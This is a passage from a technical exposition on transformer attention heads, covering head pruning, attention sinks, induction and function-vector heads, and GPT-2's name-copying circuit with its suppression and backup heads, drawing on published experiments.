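
A larger λ penalizes open gates more heavily, so the model keeps fewer heads. The damage from removing heads was measured in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations.

The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 48 heads. Removing 38 of them lowered the model's BLEU score of about 29.6 by 0.15. In Vaswani and colleagues' experiments, using one wide head per layer instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9. On subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, a model with four encoder heads scored within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

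Heads with recognisable roles tended to survive longest. When 17 heads were left, they still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. But training continued during pruning, so the surviving heads could change, and some positional heads began to track grammar as well. The experiment shows that ten heads can learn to do the work of 48, but not that the other 38 were useless before pruning.

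The extra heads also seem to help during training. Voita and colleagues pruned one model from 144 heads of all kinds to 36, and it scored 29.06, while a model that had the same 36 heads from the start scored 28.56.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. Their English-to-French model had 96 encoder heads. When they removed one head at a time, only eight of the removals made a statistically reliable difference, and four of those improved the translations.

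They then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. To avoid choosing a head that was good only by luck, they picked it on one set of texts and tested it on another. In BERT, cutting any one layer this way did not make the model reliably worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model, cutting made no reliable difference for half of the layers.

Some parts of a model, however, evidently do need several heads. When Michel and colleagues kept only one head in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence, the model lost 13.56 BLEU out of about 36, even though they picked the best head using the test texts themselves. With the stricter procedure, it lost 18.89.

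Removing heads throughout the model also did more harm than the single removals suggest. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped sharply. If two heads pass on the same information, the model can lose either one without harm, but not both.

### Why a head must put its weight somewhere

A specialised head often doesn't apply to the word being processed. A head that links objects to their verbs is irrelevant to most words, yet the softmax makes its weights sum to 1 at every position. Clark and colleagues found that in BERT's middle layers, more than half of all the weight fell on the marker that separates pieces of text, which would have got about 1/64 if the heads had spread their weight evenly. In the head for direct objects, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to this marker. Changing the weight on it barely affected BERT's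 output, so Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to it amounts to doing nothing.

Engineers call such a position an attention sink. In models that write text, it is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. The first token suits this role because every later position can read it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token also has unusually small values and keys. It still gets a high score because its keys point in a direction that matches the queries well.

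Suppose the words in "Mary met John yesterday" have the values 4, 1, 2 and 1, as in the earlier example, and a start marker with a value of 0 precedes them. If a head gives the marker a score of 5 and each word a score of 0, the marker gets a weight of about 0.97 and the head passes on about 0.05. Without the marker, the same scores would give each word a weight of 0.25, and the head would pass on 2, an unneeded blend of all four words.

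*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a model to form an attention sink. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model put much weight on an ordinary token when it should output zero, that token's value would have to be close to zero, which would leave the model nothing to average when the trigger came. Only the first token, which carries no content in this task, can safely take the weight. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

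Ran-Milo also showed that the sink disappears if the weights don't have to sum to 1. A head that turns negative scores into weights of zero can solve the same task without a sink. The extra softmax term in DeepSeek-V4 is another way to avoid a sink.

### How much weight goes to the first token

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in Google's Gemma 7B that reacts to apostrophes. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker the smallest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream right after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

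They also counted heads with strong sinks in three sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. A head had a strong sink if, on average, it put at least 80% of its weight on the first token.

| Model | Heads | Share with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

The largest model has nearly 16 times as many heads as the smallest, but only about six times as many heads without a strong sink (roughly 3,500 against 550). A head count therefore overstates how many selections a model makes at once, and by more in larger models.

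Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit how much information mixes between positions. This mixing happens in every layer, and after many layers the vectors could become too alike to tell apart. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt for Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had first removed the start marker. Small models they trained on stretches of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches developed many, as the theory predicts.

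In another set of small models, the sink formed at the first token even if training had never included a start marker. But when a model that had always seen the marker in first place was run without it, its sinks vanished and its average prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Its perplexity, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same error, rose from 15 to about 1,900.

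This shows that the model relied on its sink, but not that every good model needs one. Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't appear in models with gated attention, where a learned gate can scale down a head's output. The theory about mixing explains why it helps to keep heads' output small, and the proof explains why a softmax head needs a sink to do this.

### Idle heads in more recent models

A head that gives 80% of its weight to the first token may still pass on useful information with the other 20%. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 open models. For each input, they zeroed the outputs of heads that seemed inactive and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

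Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could silence about 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The best sign of an inactive head was usually a small output compared with other heads in its layer. When they selected heads only by attention weight on the first token, they could silence less than 5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could silence only 17% of heads, whereas Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in 46%. The two groups used different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many heads with strong sinks still contribute.

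A head can also be idle on one kind of text and active on another. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to various tokens in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia articles. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that, on ordinary prose, idle heads in Llama 2 tend to use both the start marker and the first punctuation mark as attention sinks, while those in Llama 3.1 8B use only the start marker.

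Permanent removal is a harder test, because the same heads are missing for every input. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads with the strongest sinks, many of them in the later layers. Removing 12.5% of the heads in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, lowered their average accuracy on a set of tests only from about 65% to 64%. Removing 25% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy from 67% to 63% and raised its perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. The model could still answer most of the multiple-choice questions but was much worse at predicting text.

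Whether a head is redundant thus depends on what we test. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, choosing heads that were redundant on a benchmark of Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity on that benchmark improved slightly, by 0.92, but the model reproduced 91.5% fewer of the passages it had memorised from its training data. Many of the removed heads were apparently storing or retrieving exact wording, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

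Later work also supports specialisation. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) inferred what heads do from their learned matrices, without running the models on any text. They searched for 20 specific operations in six language models and also generated a description for each head. Human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads. A plausible description is weaker evidence than a removal experiment, though the 20 operations were causally linked to the models' predictions.

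Specialised and redundant heads may have a common explanation. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that having several heads reduces interference between the different relations a model has to track, but that each head needs keys of a certain size to work well. This fits the results of Vaswani and colleagues, whose model translated best with a moderate number of heads. On this account, a model with more heads than it needs to separate these relations can safely lose some.

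Having too many heads is not the only reason they overlap, however. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, found that using fewer, wider heads did not reduce the overlap. Overlap fell when each head subtracted one set of attention weights from another, which allows negative weights.

### How heads come to differ

All the heads start with random matrices, and training adjusts them together, with no roles assigned in advance. Michel and colleagues tested the effect of removing heads from a small German-to-English model at different stages of training. During the first two passes through the training data, performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the BLEU score.

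In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) mathematically analyzed a simplified model, a single layer whose heads must find one informative token among noisy ones. In one version, the informative token contains a constant pattern and a second pattern that is positive or negative at random. All the heads quickly learn the constant pattern. Little then seems to change for about ten times as long, until some heads align with the positive version of the second pattern and others with the negative one. With more patterns to learn, the heads separate in several steps, starting with the pattern that varies most.

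The heads take time to separate because they start out so similar. Two identical heads would receive identical adjustments and never separate, so the split has to grow from small random differences between them.

Even after the split, heads with an ordinary softmax learned mixtures of patterns. They also added noise, because a head still produced output when it matched nothing in the input. When Sagitova and colleagues made all the heads share one total of weight, the heads specialised more cleanly, with roughly one pattern each. A strong match in one head then left less weight for the others, much as targets compete in the shared-resource account of human tracking.

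The simplified model has only one layer and no residual stream, so it may not describe large models well. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads do no harm in a related theory. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in a small two-layer model, where two heads took one role and two took another. Accuracy rose in sudden jumps with a single head but smoothly with several, so a smooth learning curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes in individual heads.

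Once heads have developed their behavior, later training seems to leave it mostly unchanged. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared several models before and after extra training to follow instructions. The distributions of attention weights, value sizes and output sizes across the heads hardly changed.

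## Induction heads

A previous-token head only records which token came before the current one. An induction head uses this record to continue a sequence that has appeared just once, earlier in the same text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears on the first page of a novel and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these heads in tiny transformers with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks.

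### From the second A back to B

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A, where each letter is one token. If the pattern repeats, the next token is B.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds a note to each position about the token before it, so the vector at B now also carries the information "after A". In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with these notes. The query at the second A matches the key "after A", which only B's position has. If that match gets a score of 5 and everything else gets 0, the weights are:

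| Position | Token | Note from the earlier head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | after A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | after B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | D | after C | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | after D | 0 | 0.007 |

The head then passes on B's value, which raises the probability of B as the next token. Where the head attends does not depend on B's identity, so the same two heads work for any pair of tokens, including a name that was not in the training data.

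*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tests this account in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's weights with the exact rule "attend to the token before", which preserved 99% of the head's contribution to the model's predictions. A simple rule for the induction head preserved only about 65% of that head's contribution, or about 75% when the rule also covered matches on two preceding tokens. The account therefore describes the previous-token head almost perfectly but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

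### Why one layer is not enough

A head's score for B depends only on the vectors at B and at the second A. In a model's first layer, the vector at B contains nothing about the token before it, so a head can't distinguish a B that follows A from a B that follows something else. Adding heads to that layer doesn't help, because they all receive the same vectors.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

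new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The value of *s*, between 0 and 1, is learned in training. If *s* is 0, B's position has A's key, and a head at the second A can find that position without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to make much better use of context, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner. The key therefore needs to contain information about the preceding token, which takes two layers in an ordinary transformer.

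GPT-2 seems to have a second method, which also takes two steps. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, and a later head uses that position to attend to the token right after it.

Induction combines parallel and sequential selection. The previous-token head adds information about the preceding token at every position in parallel. If a whole passage repeats, the induction head can also find the right continuation for every token in it in parallel as the model processes the text. But the induction head can't select B until the earlier layer has finished. Adding heads to a layer lets a model make more selections in parallel, but it takes another layer to make one selection depend on the result of another.

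### Scoring a head

To find induction heads, researchers show a model a random sequence of tokens twice and measure how much weight each head gives to the right place. The random order prevents the head from relying on familiar phrases. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the score for a sequence of N tokens as

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

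where a(i, j) is the weight that the head at position i gives to position j.

With N = 4, the model reads A B C D A B C D. The formula averages the weights from the second A (position 5) to the first B (position 2), from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7. A head that spread its weight evenly over every position it could read would score (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3, or about 0.17. With the 1,000 tokens that Bajaj and colleagues used, such a head would score below 0.001.

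The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. In their larger models, they found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its probability.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. The difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms) at first, then jumped to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (e⁰·⁴) at the 500th position as at the 50th.

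Induction heads formed in the same window of training in every model with more than one layer. The change left a visible bump in the overall training error curve. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would predict "Dursley" because it had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

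The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that a model may first learn to combine its layers at that point in training, which would make other mechanisms possible along with induction.

The best causal evidence came from removing heads in small models of one to six layers. In the models without feed-forward networks, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in the models with feed-forward networks, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that they accounted for most of it only suggestive. The evidence for larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, was correlational, because the researchers had no removal experiments for them and only 14 or 15 snapshots of training.

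They still suspected that induction heads were behind most in-context learning in large models, partly because some of these heads did more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching next word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the random-token test, which suggests that an induction head can match similar items as well as identical ones.

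### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", it should answer "short". Literal induction doesn't help here, because "tall" has not appeared earlier in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy.

Later work found heads whose output encodes a task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this output, called a function vector, to a model's calculations can make it perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

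To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task:

score = p(correct answer, output replaced) − p(correct answer, output not replaced)

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10. This score measures the head's effect on the answer, while the induction score measures where the head attends.

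Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. But most function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads.

This seems to have misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy fell about as much as with random removal in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

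The pattern reversed on the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. The 2022 account therefore holds fairly well for predicting later tokens, but not for few-shot tasks in large models.

Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Removing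 induction heads during training would test this.

Another removal experiment seems to contradict them, but its results have other possible explanations. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples and asked it to judge whether strings of letters, such as XHXH, followed a pattern. With three or more of its 1,024 heads removed, its accuracy on patterned strings fell by about 75 percentage points. But with three heads removed, it got better at recognising strings without a pattern, so it may have begun to answer "no pattern" more often. Removing more heads sometimes made its output unreadable. Doan and colleagues chose the heads by induction score alone, so some of them may have been function-vector heads.

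How engineers build a model also affects how much it relies on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison on three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. One was an ordinary transformer, another started with four layers and grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran text through eight of its layers twice.

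In all three models, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the gain on later tokens depended more on induction heads. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a large share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one did. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of them came from only two. Each copy trained separately after the duplication.

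### Recalling a list in order

Psychologists study memory for order by asking people to recall a list of words. After recalling one word, people tend to recall one of its neighbours next. The word that followed it in the list is the most likely, then the word before it, and words further away are gradually less likely. Bajaj and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions.

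Each model read 500 common words in random order, and then one word from the middle of the list again. In five of the eight models, the most likely next word was clearly the one that had followed the repeated word the first time. None showed the gradual decline on both sides of the peak that people show. The peaks were also low. The original version of Gemma gave the following word a probability of 7%, compared with 0.2% if all 500 words were equally likely.

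Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced this preference. In the instruction-trained version of Mistral, the probability was 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. The result for the original Gemma is less convincing, because its probability fell to 0.2% without the induction heads but also fell to 0.5% without the same number of random heads.

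A more demanding task gave models examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to copy. Only Llama and Qwen reliably learned it. The table shows the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model went on to the letter that had followed it in the list:

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
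|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-trained | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 induction heads clearly does more damage than removing 50 other heads. Both instruction-trained models fail when any 100 heads are removed, so the comparison at that level provides little evidence about induction in particular.

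The reported induction scores are also hard to reconcile with another finding. The heads of the original Llama 3.1 8B average 0.34, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. But Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of this model's heads put at least 80% of their weight on the first token, and such a head can't score above 0.2. Unless the heads behave very differently on repeated random words, the scores may not measure quite what the formula describes.

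Still, these removals extend the causal evidence from models of at most six layers to models with billions of parameters, at least for copying in order. But this kind of recall doesn't require attention heads. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found the same preference for the following token in two Mamba-type models, which instead condense the text into a running state. We therefore can't infer the mechanism from the behaviour alone, just as we can't for the cueing benefit, which also appears in networks without an attention mechanism.

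### Copying with fewer induction heads

Much of what a language model does is copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training set also appear earlier in the text, within a window of some 4,000 tokens. An ordinary transformer handles a copied token like any other. Its heads retrieve the token's identity, and then the output layer converts the position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, corrections pass back through this layer, which is far narrower than the vocabulary. In a small test model, more than 99% of the training signal's magnitude was lost there.

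A copy-paste model has an additional way to produce a token. A pointer compares the final vector at the current position with those at earlier positions and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights. The weight on a position counts directly as the probability of the token there. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

p = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary) + λ × p(pointer)

The model learns to set λ for each prediction, and can lower it when there is nothing suitable to copy. In the sequence A B C D A, suppose the ordinary output gives B a probability of 0.05, the pointer puts 0.9 of its weight on B, and λ is 0.8. The combined probability of B is (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.73.

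Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the pointer. They tested the largest ones on a sequence of 64 random tokens shown twice, counting every head that scored above 0.3 as an induction head. The models with the pointer had 4 such heads, against 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, but copied better. Those with full attention in all or some of their layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew longer. With 1,024 tokens shown twice, the ordinary model with full attention in every layer did worse than if it had assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary.

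Here the model with fewer induction heads is better at copying, so their number is a poor guide to how well a model copies. Treating the heads as a sign of the ability to use context had seemed natural because the two appeared together in research from 2022. An ordinary model may develop many induction heads partly because these heads work around its output layer.

The pointer is still a form of attention, a softmax over earlier positions much like one extra head at the end of the model. Because it compares only two vectors at a time, it can't link the second A to B unless earlier layers have already connected them.

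## Copying heads that cooperate and oppose one another

An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ordinary sentences often contain several tokens that a model could copy, and choosing between them can take many heads. The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural answer is "Mary", but an induction head at the last word would copy "the", which followed the earlier "to".

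Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model arrives at "Mary". They measured its preference by subtracting John's logit from Mary's. A logit is the score a token gets before the final softmax turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

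### From the repeated name to the answer

A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 of the model's 144 heads that together do something similar. They sorted them into seven classes (the layers run from 0 to 11, and the S stands for "subject"):

| Class | Heads | Layers | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
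|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" | notes that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the name as a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" | marks the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | last "to" | second "John" | steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | last "to" | "Mary" | raises "Mary" |
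| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | last "to" | "Mary" | lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9 to 11 | last "to" | mostly names | raises "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The output of the induction heads would normally make "went" more likely after the second "John". In this circuit, later heads use the same output to detect that "John" is a repeat and to locate its first appearance. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the later heads do this.

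The S-inhibition heads move this information from the second "John" to the last word, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy it. They seem to copy names in general. When the researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

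### Testing one link at a time

Wang and colleagues used a method they called path patching to test whether one head's output changes what another head does. To find out whether a certain head in layer 8 affects the name movers' queries, for example, they run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The second sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name. They save the output of every head in both runs.

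The researchers then run the original sentence but give the layer 8 head its output from the other sentence. All the other heads keep their original outputs, so the change can't travel through them. The researchers record the name movers' resulting queries. In a final run on the original sentence, they insert only those altered queries and let the model recalculate everything after them. If Mary's lead shrinks, the layer 8 head was contributing to it through the name movers' queries. They average each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

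The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They found the name movers by patching the links from each head to the final output, then found the four S-inhibition heads by patching the links to the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads depended on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads depended on the previous-token heads.

A related experiment separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. If the order of "Mary" and the first "John" is swapped, for example, the name signal stays right but the position signal becomes wrong. The researchers inserted outputs from altered sentences like this one and found that the right name's lead was roughly

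2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal counts as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured lead was −0.99. With both reversed, it gives −3.30, against a measured −3.16. In that case the name movers attended to "John" and copied it as strongly as they normally copy "Mary".

### What the circuit leaves out

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The right name still led by about 3.10, or 87% of the original lead. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model, so a good match doesn't prove that a list of heads is complete. When the researchers searched for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model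 differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, so the model evidently has other ways to find the answer.

This account of the circuit also assumes that the feed-forward networks are in place. With all of them removed except the first, the model scored the wrong name 1.1 higher than the right one.

Researchers did use the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a third "John" added instead, the share was 0.4%.

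Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the 26 heads also explain the model's ordinary mistakes, which it makes on fewer than 1% of these sentences. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the model's other mistakes, the circuit gave the right name.

They then added 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit. On new sentences, this raised the agreement on errors from 14% to 75% and barely changed the agreement on correct answers. Random additions of the same kind reached 41% at most. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. In 107 of the 137 newly explained errors, the circuit switched to the right name when these heads received information about a "snack" instead of the original object. The choice between the two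 names therefore depends partly on the object, which should be irrelevant.

### Heads that push the other way

The two negative name movers attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but they make it less likely. This no longer looks like a defect when other text is considered. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on a large sample of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data.

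In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. A negative head's query reflects this prediction and matches the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word and lowers its probability, which leaves more probability for "war". The same mechanism lowers the probability of "Mary" in the other sentence, where the copied word is correct, but the negative heads are not strong enough to change the answer.

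To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change with only suppression kept / change with the head removed)

The result was 76.9%, meaning that if removing the head shifts the predictions by 1 unit, keeping only copy suppression shifts them by about 0.23. This is a strong result for an account of a head's role across ordinary text, since most accounts of heads cover one narrow task. We can't predict from it exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

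The reason such heads develop is also uncertain. They may correct naive copying by earlier layers or make the model less overconfident. Removing this one head's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

Suppression has a more obvious use when a model has to list several answers to one question. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that attention to the answers already given lowers their logits in the later layers, which helps the model give a new one.

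### Heads that take over

The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Heads that had previously contributed little copied the name instead. The researchers called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two favour "John".

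McDougall and colleagues found that part of the recovery comes from the negative heads. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they attend to the name less and lower its score less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers no longer copy it.

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured how much the groups depend on one another by removing them separately and together. If the groups worked independently, the effect of removing two together would equal the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

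| Groups removed | Sum of separate effects on the right name's lead | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups (one sentence template) | −0.81 | −1.87 |
| Name movers and negative heads (eight sentence forms) | +1.97 | +0.14 |

Removing both the name movers and the backups does more than twice the damage expected from their separate effects, because each group compensates for the loss of the other. Removing the negative heads alone raises the right name's lead by 2.27, but once the name movers are gone, removing them raises it by only about 0.44. A head's contribution therefore depends on which other heads are working.

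Such compensation also occurs in ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on a million tokens and found that later parts of Pythia-1B partly made up for the loss of many late-layer heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes something similar for whole attention layers when models recall facts, and raises the question of whether we should credit a result to the layer that normally produces it or to the ones that would replace it.

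Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But dropout can't fully explain compensation, because McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without it.

### One answer from several selections

The answer "Mary" depends on the summed outputs of the name movers, negative heads and backup heads, each of which selects separately at the last word.

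James described attending to one thing and withdrawing from others as parts of a single act. In this circuit, different heads do the two parts. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads come closest to controlling the answer, since reversing their signals reverses it. But there are four of them, and they pass on information from earlier heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all four from the circuit, the right name's lead dropped to 0.24. With any one of them left in place, the lead was between 0.43 and 1.01, so each had some effect without the other three.

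The balance between copying and suppression also takes time to develop. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how three Pythia models performed on the same task during training. Early on, all three preferred the repeated name. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the smallest model chose correctly only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. Some heads were already copying "John", but the head that would later suppress it put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". By the end of training, that head put 93% of its attention there.

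The researchers then copied that head's parameters from the fully trained model into the early one, and the early model's accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The fully trained model, however, doesn't need the head for most of these sentences. When the researchers replaced the head's output in that model with an average, the right name's lead fell from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose correctly 78% of the time. In the two larger models, accuracy after the same kind of removal was 90% and 99%.

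### Finding facts in a long text

The name movers copy one of two names from a few words back. Retrieval heads copy in a similar way, but over thousands of words. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head's largest attention weight fell on that token in the needle just as the model produced it. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies.

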